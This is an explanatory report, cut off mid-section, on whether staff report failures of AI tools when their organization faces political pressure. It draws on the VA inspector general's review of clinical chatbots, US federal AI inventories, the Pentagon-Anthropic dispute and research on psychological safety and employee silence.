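# Whether staff report AI failures when their organization is under political pressure

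## What counts as an AI failure, a report and political pressure

Public agencies and companies use AI to sort claims, draft letters, flag odd payments and advise their staff. When one of these tools goes wrong, the staff who use it every day are often the first who could notice. Whether they tell anyone, and whether the people they tell pass it on, depends partly on the organization, including how much its political leaders have staked on the tool working. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in hospitals, aviation and the civil service, but there is still little direct evidence on AI.

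If an agency says that its AI tool works and that no complaints have come in, an outsider can conclude from that statement only that no complaint reached whoever made it. The tool may be fine. It may also be failing in a way nobody has noticed, or staff may have noticed and kept quiet, or a supervisor may have heard about it informally and not passed it on. The terms need precise definitions because an agency can truthfully deny having had any "incidents" while having had many failures.

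### How much AI governments use

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. They listed more than 3,600 for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning roughly that the AI's output is the main basis for what happens to someone or something. Agencies must report what they have done about the risks of high-impact uses, such as testing, monitoring or offering an appeal. Brookings found some of that information missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. The agencies may have safeguards they didn't report, but an outsider can't tell.

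Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the rise in listed AI uses from 2024 to 2025 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%, mostly because they start from different 2024 totals. The first counts 1,757 uses in 2024, and the Brookings percentages imply about 2,100. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 list had reached a pilot or deployment. When FedScoop asked whether the increase reflected better reporting or more AI, Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA had listed 425 uses, up from a handful.

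The inventory also leaves out many uses of AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It let other agencies certify certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without describing each one, unless the use was high-impact. Surveys of workers capture some of what the inventory misses. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Gallup's researcher Makridis, reports that at the end of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 21% used it daily or several times a week.

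A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house portal to commercial AI models, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). This conflicts with the headline of an article published a day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which also relied on a senior official. These figures count people who opened the tool, so the 1.7 million includes anyone who tried it once, got nonsense and never went back.

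### Failures, incidents and near misses

A *deployed AI tool* is one that an organization's staff or the public use, rather than one still in testing. An *AI failure* occurs when such a tool gives wrong, harmful or unauthorized results, or does not do what the organization adopted it to do.

To shorten the wait for a decision, a benefits office might buy an AI tool that reads claimants' documents and proposes a monthly payment. If caseworkers have to retype half the fields and the wait stays as long as before, that is an AI failure, even if no claimant has lost money.

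An *incident* is an AI failure that caused harm or breached a rule. For example, the tool reads a one-off back payment as regular monthly income, and the office cuts a claimant's rent support for two months. A *near miss* is a failure that someone caught, or that by luck did no harm. The tool might make the same mistake, but a caseworker thinks the income looks odd and checks it before the letter goes out, or the claimant happens to have withdrawn the claim the day before. A near miss has the same cause as an incident, so staff can learn from it without anyone being harmed, but it is also very easy to forget.

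Other bodies draw the lines a little differently, which matters to anyone comparing counts. For the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies that sets many policy standards, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

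- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. Its definition of an incident is broader than the one above because it covers events that happen before anyone deploys the tool, such as a developer infringing copyright in training. It is also narrower, because breaking an agency's own rules doesn't count unless one of the four harms follows.

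The retyping caseworkers don't fit either category very well, because nobody has suffered a harm on the list and perhaps nobody is about to. But a tool that doesn't save the time it was promised to save is the kind of failure a political leader would least like to hear about. A reporting system that covers only harm will miss it.

### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

The terms for how staff respond to an AI failure come from general workplace research and need little change for AI. *Voice* means raising a problem at work with someone who could act on it. A caseworker who tells her team leader "it's counting back pay as income again" has used voice, even if she doesn't fill in a form.

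*Silence* means withholding a problem one knows about, so it doesn't include failing to notice an error, and remedies for silence won't help with that. Researchers distinguish two motives. *Defensive silence* comes from fear, as when a caseworker on probation says nothing because she thinks she could lose her job for complaining. *Acquiescent silence* comes from believing that speaking is useless, as when she reported an error in March and the tool still makes it in June. The two look identical from outside, but a promise of protection helps only with defensive silence, while acquiescent silence calls for somebody to fix the tool.

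*Whistleblowing* is when a current or former member of an organization reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on the report. It overlaps with voice but requires a more serious problem than an irritating tool. A claimant who complains about a wrong decision is not a whistleblower, because they are not an insider. *Retaliation* is punishing a person for a report, for example by dismissing them, transferring them or excluding them from work. Exclusion can be hard to prove, because people can stop inviting a colleague to meetings without signing anything.

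A report is *internal* if it stays within the organization, such as one made to a supervisor, a technical help desk or an ethics office, and *external* if it goes to a regulator, a legislature, a court or a journalist. The distinction is less clear for contractors, because an engineer who tells the agency that her company's product is faulty is reporting outside her employer but within the project. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

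In a *confidential report*, the receiver knows who the reporter is and must protect that identity. In an *anonymous report*, nobody knows who the reporter is. Organizations often mislabel one as the other. A confidential reporter has to trust the receiver, but the receiver can ask her follow-up questions. An anonymous reporter doesn't have to trust anyone, though the details of her report can still give her away, for example if only two people handled the claim in question. Both kinds of report go through a *reporting channel*, which is a route to someone with the duty or power to act.

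### What political pressure consists of

*Political pressure* is pressure from elected leaders, their appointees or a government on what an organization may admit. Elected leaders are entitled to set policy, including by telling an agency to use AI. Such an order becomes political pressure once admitting a failure would mean contradicting the people who gave it. They can exert this pressure in several ways, few of which look like censorship.

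One form of political pressure is *politicization*, which means filling an agency's senior posts with people chosen for loyalty to the political leadership. A report sent up the hierarchy then reaches someone with a personal stake in the answer. Dismissal is a more direct form of pressure. Federal employees on probation, which can last up to three years, are easier to dismiss than others, and Brookings notes that many of the government's AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year when the workforce cuts of early 2025 began. These specialists were presumably among the people best placed to recognize a failing tool, but it is unclear how many of them left.

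Political pressure can affect a whole office through its budget. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) recounts that a small federal unit that checked the security of cloud computing services was an early target of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. An agency with fewer checkers will find fewer faults, even if nobody suppresses a report.

Bad news about a technology does more harm to leaders who have publicly promised that it will succeed. President Trump and his Cabinet say that AI will make the country richer, safer and more efficient if it adopts the technology fast enough. Dudley points out that the Obama administration talked about cloud computing in nearly the same words, so such promises are not limited to one party.

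Ordering or urging staff to adopt a particular tool is a stronger form of pressure. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was encouraging staff to use GenAI.mil, and officials were boasting of the reports to Congress they had produced with it. Hale does not report that anyone told staff to hide errors. But an analyst who found an invented figure in one of those reports might hesitate to report it, knowing that her superiors had publicly boasted about them.

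Support from leaders can also encourage staff to use AI. Federal technologists told Brookings that White House directives, under both Biden and Trump, had given them cover to try things in a cautious bureaucracy. In public organizations that have adopted AI, Makridis found that 65% of employees whose managers support the technology use it frequently, compared with 37% where support is low. Because these findings are about use, they don't show whether an enthusiastic manager hears about more failures, because staff use AI more and feel free to talk about it, or fewer, because nobody wants to dampen the manager's enthusiasm.

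### How it reaches a private company

A government can put pressure on an AI company through its purchases, by holding up the company's products or by restricting its business, though it can't appoint the company's managers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest recent example of pressure through purchases and restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

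The courts have split over what to call this. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation. Lin said the government was free to stop using Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for publicly criticizing the administration, the German broadcaster DW reported. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk. The rulings don't flatly contradict each other. The law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had relied on two separate statutes, and Lin's order stopped the designation under only one.

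The dispute was over permitted uses. No employee had reported an AI failure, and nobody had blocked such a report. But the case does show how severely the government can punish a company that sells to it. Managers at other government suppliers may well consider that when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing test result.

Control over product releases is a newer form of political pressure. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the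 Chokepoint State*, had objected from the start that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Vetting might well reveal failures, since the government sees each model early, but a company that doesn't know the terms of approval has to guess which admissions will count against it.

### Where commercial pressure comes in

*Commercial pressure* comes from customers, investors and competitors, and it can silence people just as effectively as political pressure. An engineer who sees her product's error rate climb a week before a contract renewal may hesitate to report it. An auditor who fears losing a client may hesitate too. Dudley found that cloud providers pay the "independent" assessors who check their security claims for the government.

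Many cases mix the two. In the benefits office example, the contractor that built the tool wants its contract renewed, and the minister has announced the savings. If the caseworker's complaint is dropped somewhere between them, it may be impossible to tell which interest was responsible, and both may have been.

A rough way to tell political pressure from commercial pressure is to ask what power is behind the threat. A government can stop buying from a company, as any unhappy customer can, but it can also tell others to stop. Before the formal designation, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth had announced a ban on military contractors' commercial dealings with the company. Judge Lin drew much the same distinction between declining to buy from a company and punishing it. The distinction also matters in practice, because someone whose employer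 hides a failure for commercial reasons can take it to a regulator, but if the pressure is political, the regulator may answer to the leaders applying it.

### Five stages of a report

Between an AI failure and its repair, a report usually has to get through five stages.

1. Someone notices that the tool is failing.
2. That person tells a colleague or a supervisor. Much here depends on *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can admit an error or ask an awkward question without being punished or humiliated.
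3. The supervisor passes the report up to people who could change the tool or switch it off. In a public agency these are often political appointees, or people who report to one.
4. If someone inside blocks the report, it leaves the organization.
5. Somebody records the failure and acts on it. The record may go into an *incident database*, a lasting, searchable collection of incidents and sometimes of near misses, where another office with the same tool could find it.

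Reports can drop out at every stage, and the losses compound, so there may be many reports at the start even if few reach the end. The stages also don't always happen in the same order. A caseworker who trusts nobody in the organization may go straight to a journalist, and sometimes a claimant's lawyer is the first to put a failure on record.

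## Noticing that an AI tool is failing

Somebody has to notice an AI failure before anyone can report it or decide to keep quiet about it. Noticing can be hard even in an office where nobody is hiding anything.

People using an AI tool often have no correct answer to check its output against. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarize a patient's history probably doesn't have time to read it all herself, so she can't easily tell what the summary left out. In benefits work, an error may not be discovered until a claimant wins an appeal months later, and the caseworker who used the tool may never hear about it.

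AI output also tends to read well whether or not it is right. A rushed human note-taker leaves gaps and half sentences that prompt readers to check the note, but a language model that has missed a penicillin allergy still produces a smooth paragraph. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General (OIG), a watchdog inside the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), cites a study of AI-written clinical notes. The AI invented things at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. It also left out 3.5% of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. That is about one major omission for every 170 relevant sentences, or roughly one in every three or four notes if a visit contains 50 such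 sentences.

Users differ a lot in how much AI output they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK family doctors, 141 of whom were using AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% corrected a tenth or less. Those who corrected little may have had better notes, or they may have read them less closely.

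Even someone who catches an error may blame herself rather than the tool. A chatbot's answer depends heavily on how the user words the request, so a bad answer can seem to be the user's fault. Professional responsibility can have the same effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied social workers who use AI to transcribe meetings and draft case notes. It found that they "assume full responsibility" for the tools but differ widely on how reliable the tools are, according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could also face "professional or legal repercussions" for the tools' inaccuracies. A social worker who sees every error as her own failure to check will probably just correct it and move on.

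### Why one clerk can't see a doubling

Errors spread thinly over many cases are especially hard to notice. In a hypothetical benefits office, 500 clerks each handle 40 cases a week with an AI tool, and an update raises the tool's error rate from 2% to 4%.

Each clerk used to encounter an average of 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 errors a week and now encounters 40 × 0.04 = 1.6. If errors occur at random, the chance of a week with no errors has fallen from 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, to 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%, and the chance of two or more has risen from 19% to 48%. A clerk who sees no errors this week therefore has no reason to worry. Even two errors may not seem unusual to her, because weeks with at least that many already happened about one week in five before the update. To be reasonably confident that the rate had doubled, she would have to keep an exact tally for about three months and recognize every error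 on sight.

Together, the 500 clerks handle 20,000 cases a week, and their errors go from 400 to 800. Chance typically moves a weekly total of 400 by about 20 (the standard deviation, √(20,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). A total of 800 is 20 standard deviations too high, so anyone who saw the total would know within a week that something had broken.

Nobody has that number unless the clerks send their errors to one place, including small ones that hardly seem worth reporting. They don't have to send every error. If they notice and report only one in ten, the weekly count still rises from 40 to 80 when the tool makes twice as many errors, while chance alone would typically move it by only about 6. This assumes that the share they report stays steady. If they got fed up and reported half that share just as the errors doubled, the count wouldn't change.

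Real errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases. In the UK survey, 38% of the doctors using these tools said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said they were more common with patients who had complex histories. A clerk who mostly handles error-prone cases might notice the problem early, while her colleagues see fewer errors and don't understand her complaints.

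### Chatbots in VA's hospitals

VA had no such place to collect errors from two chatbots that its clinicians were using. The chatbots are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and staff may use both with patient information. A clinician can paste in the transcript of a visit, ask for a note and copy the result into the patient's record. VA's health system, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), has 171 medical centers and more than 1,000 outpatient clinics, according to Military Times (2026).

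VA OIG began its review in October 2025 and finished analyzing the evidence in February 2026. Its inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, interviewed leaders in VHA and the department's technology office, and searched the system staff use to report safety problems. They used Copilot Chat themselves to go through the material, then checked its output against the originals.

The VA Office of Inspector General was worried enough about generative AI at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) to publish a memorandum early, on January 15, 2026. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the technology's risks. Two small teams were driving VHA's AI work through an informal collaboration, and they had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they rolled out the chatbots.

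According to the final report, published on June 11, VA could not measure how much clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. The inspectors' best evidence was an app where staff shared prompts, the instructions they give a chatbot. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarizing care and 6 for something else. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots, but that number isn't in the report. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that it came from adding up the active users of two online discussion sites, 10,997 and 4,835.

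VA did have figures on the benefits. More than 95,000 users had signed up for VA GPT, and they reported saving an average of two to three hours a week, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. British councils may also have trouble noticing failures. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the approach to evaluating AI transcription in social work "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

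VHA records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none, but it had no category for AI. The patient safety center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the drop-down list of causes, and no formal decision had followed. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient and never mention the chatbot. For instance, a wrong dose that a doctor copied from an AI-drafted note might be recorded as a medication error. VA couldn't search the medical records instead, because it couldn't tell which ones AI had helped to write.

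With so many users, something worth reporting probably happened. But the inspectors don't describe testing the chatbots' accuracy or checking patients' notes for errors, and the only interviews they list are with leaders. They established that VA would have had trouble noticing a pattern of failures. It is still unknown whether there was one, or whether any patient was harmed.

### Why VA had no safeguards for the chatbots

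The federal rules for high-impact AI come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an assessment of the likely impact
- ongoing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the tool
- human oversight
- a remedy or appeal for people it affects
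- a way for users and the public to give feedback

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, among other things, human health and safety. OMB presumes that AI used in that way for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. An official who thinks a particular use in a presumed category doesn't meet the definition has to put that in writing.

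VA did not identify either chatbot as high-impact. Its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines, and they stressed the user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links, while a chatbot writes new text, such as an entry in a medical record.

A VA official had offered a better argument after the January memorandum, telling Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026). OMB accepts that AI can play a part in treatment without being a principal basis for it, and a doctor who heavily rewrites a draft could reasonably claim to be using AI that way. But OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. And the next doctor to read the note may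 rely on it without having been at the visit.

VA's treatment of another tool makes its position harder to defend. Ambient AI Scribe listens to visits and drafts notes, which is similar to what most of the shared clinical prompts asked the chatbots to do. VA classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards while it was still a pilot. An employee of Abridge, a company that supplies the technology, said clinicians can rate or comment on each note and a national VA team audits a sample. Both features would help people notice failures, though the account comes from a sponsored article, Becker’s Hospital Review's *How the country’s largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, and is partly a sales pitch. VA GPT's users had a discussion site with 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. A complaint there might get a sympathetic answer, but VA had no formal mechanism to turn it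 into a tracked risk.

The inspectors attributed the difference partly to priorities. Leaders said they had put rapid access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB had ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation", though in the same memorandum it asked for risk management in proportion to the risk. VA OIG concluded that the emphasis on reducing barriers had influenced oversight decisions, but it did not find that anyone had suppressed a report. The pressure from above acted earlier, by making it less likely that anyone would build a way to detect failures.

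### What VA changed

In response to the January memorandum, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system. It also planned to teach staff to recognize and report AI-related safety events, and to consider AI when investigating the causes of an incident.

In the final report, VA OIG asked VHA to define which clinical uses of the chatbots it permits, to evaluate whether they need the same safeguards as the scribe, and to include AI in its patient safety programs. VHA agreed with the first recommendation in principle and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. VA OIG still listed them as open in July 2026. By then John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed the response, had resigned, citing his family and health. According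 to Bureaucracy Times, VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced in March that he was leaving too. Other people will therefore have to carry out the plan.

VHA's promised guidance includes testing and monitoring, but also "penalties for inappropriate use" of generative AI. Some such penalties may be necessary, but a clinician who reports a chatbot's error also reveals that she used it. If she isn't sure her use was permitted, she has a good reason to fix the note without reporting the error.

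### What to put in a first report

A first report has to give the recipient enough information to check the problem and match it with other people's reports. Six items cover most of this information. The examples below use the invented benefits tool that counts back pay as income.

| Item | Example | Why staff may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The document reader, used at 10:20 on June 3 | The supplier may update the tool without telling users |
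| Input | A bank statement showing one back payment | Privacy rules may forbid copying it, or the user may not have saved the prompt |
| Output | "Monthly income: $1,900" | The user may have typed over it |
| How someone found the error | The caseworker compared it with the award letter | She usually has this |
| How often it happens | Three times in about 60 claims | She sees only her own cases |
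| Who is affected | Claimants with back pay; this one has had no letter yet | Nobody has marked the records that AI helped to write |

The version matters because a tool can change while keeping the same name. During VA OIG's review, neither chatbot could search the web, but VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could. A report of outdated medical advice from before that change describes a somewhat different tool from the later one. Users often can't see a version number, but if they note the date and time, a technician may be able to look it up.

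Saving the input lets someone else try it again. OMB tells agencies without access to the underlying model to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the output. A help desk can check a single complaint the same way. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a good answer on the second attempt doesn't prove that the user was mistaken. If the input contains personal details, the reporter can instead give the number of a case that an authorized colleague can open.

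A frequency such as "three in about 60" is more useful than "often", because whoever collects the reports can add it to other people's figures. It is still a rough guess, since the caseworker may have missed other errors among the 60. She can rarely find out how many people the tool has affected across the office, and the organization may not know either, as at VA. She should write "unknown" for that number and send the report anyway, because an early report may stop a wrong letter from going out.

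## Telling a supervisor

A caseworker who notices that the benefits tool counts back pay as income will probably tell her team leader before anyone else. Doing so takes a minute but could go badly, because the team leader may have recommended the tool or may hear the remark as an excuse for slow work. Researchers have studied conversations like this for more than fifty years, but mostly in hospitals, offices and software projects, so applying their findings to AI tools involves some guesswork.

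### What psychological safety means

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gives the standard definition of psychological safety, a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". An interpersonal risk is the chance of looking ignorant, incompetent or disruptive to others. The belief belongs to the team rather than to any one member, and it can differ between teams in the same building. Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that psychological safety is "very much a local phenomenon", typically found in groups of four to 20 people.

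Trust differs slightly from psychological safety. Trust means giving other people the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety means expecting them to give it to you (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017, *Psychological Safety*). A caseworker may trust her team leader to run the office well and still expect an eye-roll if she raises a half-formed worry about the software.

Psychological safety is also different from comfort. A close-knit team can be pleasant to work in because nobody ever disagrees. According to Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's paper, she distinguished psychological safety from closeness, lax standards and constant cheerfulness.

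Job security differs from psychological safety because it depends on the employment contract and on people outside the team. An official who is hard to dismiss may still keep quiet because her team leader sneers at questions, while a temp on a friendly team may speak freely and then lose her job when the budget runs out. Researchers don't always distinguish between the two, though. William Kahn's 1990 definition of psychological safety included consequences for a person's career.

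### Better-led wards recorded more errors

Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors, but in a study published in 1996 she found that they recorded more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes her method. She studied eight randomly selected units from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 55% of those she asked, filled in a questionnaire about their unit.

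Investigators recorded more errors in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. The correlation was .74, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between recorded errors and how well staff thought their unit performed was .76.

Either the well-run units made more mistakes, or their staff hid fewer. Edmondson had some evidence for the second explanation. Coaching correlated .79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone volunteered them. It correlated .31 with errors that also turned up in the charts, which could easily be chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

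Managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error said she was treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, Harvard Magazine reported. But Edmondson could not separate the errors staff made from the errors somebody detected, so she could not say which units were safer for patients. A manager comparing two benefits offices would have the same difficulty, because the office with more complaints about its AI tool may have a better team leader rather than a worse tool.

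In a 1999 paper, Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behavior, such as asking for feedback and discussing mistakes, and this behavior helped explain why they also performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability made no difference to learning once she accounted for psychological safety.

Many researchers have since used her questionnaire. Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. After they adjusted for the imprecision of questionnaires, psychological safety correlated .62 with learning behavior among individuals and .52 among groups. The correlation with voice was weaker, at .31 (.27 before the adjustment), based on eight samples with 4,758 people.

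If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of .31 means that about 60% of people who feel safer than average also speak up more than average, compared with 40% of those who feel less safe. That difference is useful, but many people who feel safe still stay quiet. Voice in these studies also means suggesting improvements, which is usually easier than telling a supervisor that her new tool gives wrong answers. Questionnaires may also inflate the results. For job performance, the correlation was .40 when someone rated the performance but only .07 when researchers had an objective measure.

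### Is it safe, and will it do any good?

Fear is only part of the reason people keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students with full-time jobs. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Asked why, 30% mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% mentioned fear of damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, came up in 22.5% of the interviews, and 20% did not want to hurt somebody else.

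Most of these answers are about whether it is safe to speak, but the danger people had in mind was often too small for any law to cover. A rule against dismissing whistleblowers doesn't protect a caseworker who expects her colleagues to stop asking her to lunch. Other answers are about whether speaking will do any good. A man at an electronics firm, who doesn't sound afraid, said that he and all his colleagues were frustrated with a system that didn't work as it should, but "nobody in Texas is responding."

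In 26 of the 34 cases, the person thought that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A team leader who has heard no complaints may therefore be the only person on the team who doesn't know about the problem. The sample is small and consists of business students who volunteered to talk about speaking to their bosses, so the 85% is not a good estimate for workers in general.

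People also follow rules about speaking up that nobody has taught them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these beliefs in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five they identified, which in a benefits office might sound like this:

- The boss will take it personally, because she helped choose the tool.
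- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss, for example by bringing it up while her director is in the meeting.
- People who point out problems don't get promoted.

An employee who follows such a rule may not feel afraid. Speaking up can simply seem out of place. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper's phrase for this, "a sense of inappropriateness". Employees can bring these rules from an earlier job and apply them even to a kind supervisor. The rule about having solid data is especially hard to follow with an AI tool, since a single clerk may need months to collect the data.

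The two judgments seem to affect different things. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found that voice and silence are barely related, with a correlation of −.15. A person either mentions a particular problem or doesn't, but she can score high on both voice and silence across many problems. Over a month, a caseworker may report a dozen misspelled names and never mention that the last update broke the income field.

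Perceived impact mattered more than psychological safety for voice, but safety mattered more for silence. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the researchers could predict, and safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. *When is silence golden?*, which pools data on 63,134 employees, also links silence closely to psychological safety. An office that promises not to punish anyone may therefore hear about some things staff had been hiding, but it won't hear much more in general until staff see that somebody fixes what they report.

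### Keeping quiet about failing software

People are slower to pass on bad news than good news, even when the bad news isn't their fault. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, as in "keeping mum". The effect is stronger when the listener has a higher rank. In several older studies that Milliken and colleagues review, subordinates played down negative information when they reported to their superiors. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor seemed to do this most, though the evidence on this is mixed.

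Researchers on software projects took up the idea because a project can be failing for years before senior managers find out. In the early 1990s, a travel reservation system called CONFIRM lost $125 million after its managers hid serious technical problems and auditors who had found them kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. A failing software project is probably the closest older parallel to a failing AI tool. In both, the people close to the work can see faults that their superiors can't, and the superiors have often promised results.

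In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnković recount the CONFIRM case and describe an experiment with 37 graduates on a master's course run by universities in Sweden and Croatia. About 70% had work experience. Each played the leader of a software project who discovers a serious fault that will cost the client money later. Nobody else knows about the fault, and nobody will ever learn that the leader knew. The leader is also about to move to a better job overseas, so the choice of whether to report the fault can't affect the leader's career.

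The graduates answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 7 ("definitely not"). They averaged 2 ("highly likely") on whether they would tell their supervisor, and 3.93, almost exactly "undecided", on whether they would go further up the hierarchy if the supervisor ignored the warning. Work experience made no significant difference.

Real employees would have more to lose than the graduates did in a role play, so the graduates' answers probably overestimate how readily employees would tell a supervisor. The graduates' hesitation about telling anyone more senior is more worrying, because the scenario had removed the usual reasons for it.

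The finer details of such experiments are less reliable. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage the project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing was involved. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. Both found that people who think someone should report bad news feel more responsible for reporting it inside the organization. But people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command in the original experiment, and more reluctant in the repeat. In the repeat, wrongdoing also had no significant effect on how responsible people felt.

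A supervisor who receives bad news may ignore it, which researchers call the "deaf effect". In the laboratory experiment behind *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation*, people tended to disregard bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. That is a problem for caseworkers, whose job does not include assessing software. A technician who hears "it's counting back pay as income again" may assume the caseworker pressed the wrong button.

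### When a form is easier than a conversation

Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, found nearly the reverse of the natural assumption that staff who feel unsafe file few reports. They studied a hospital department that treats cancer with radiation, where staff could report errors and near misses through a web form, either by name or anonymously. A committee met weekly to review the submissions, and one of its members investigated and proposed solutions.

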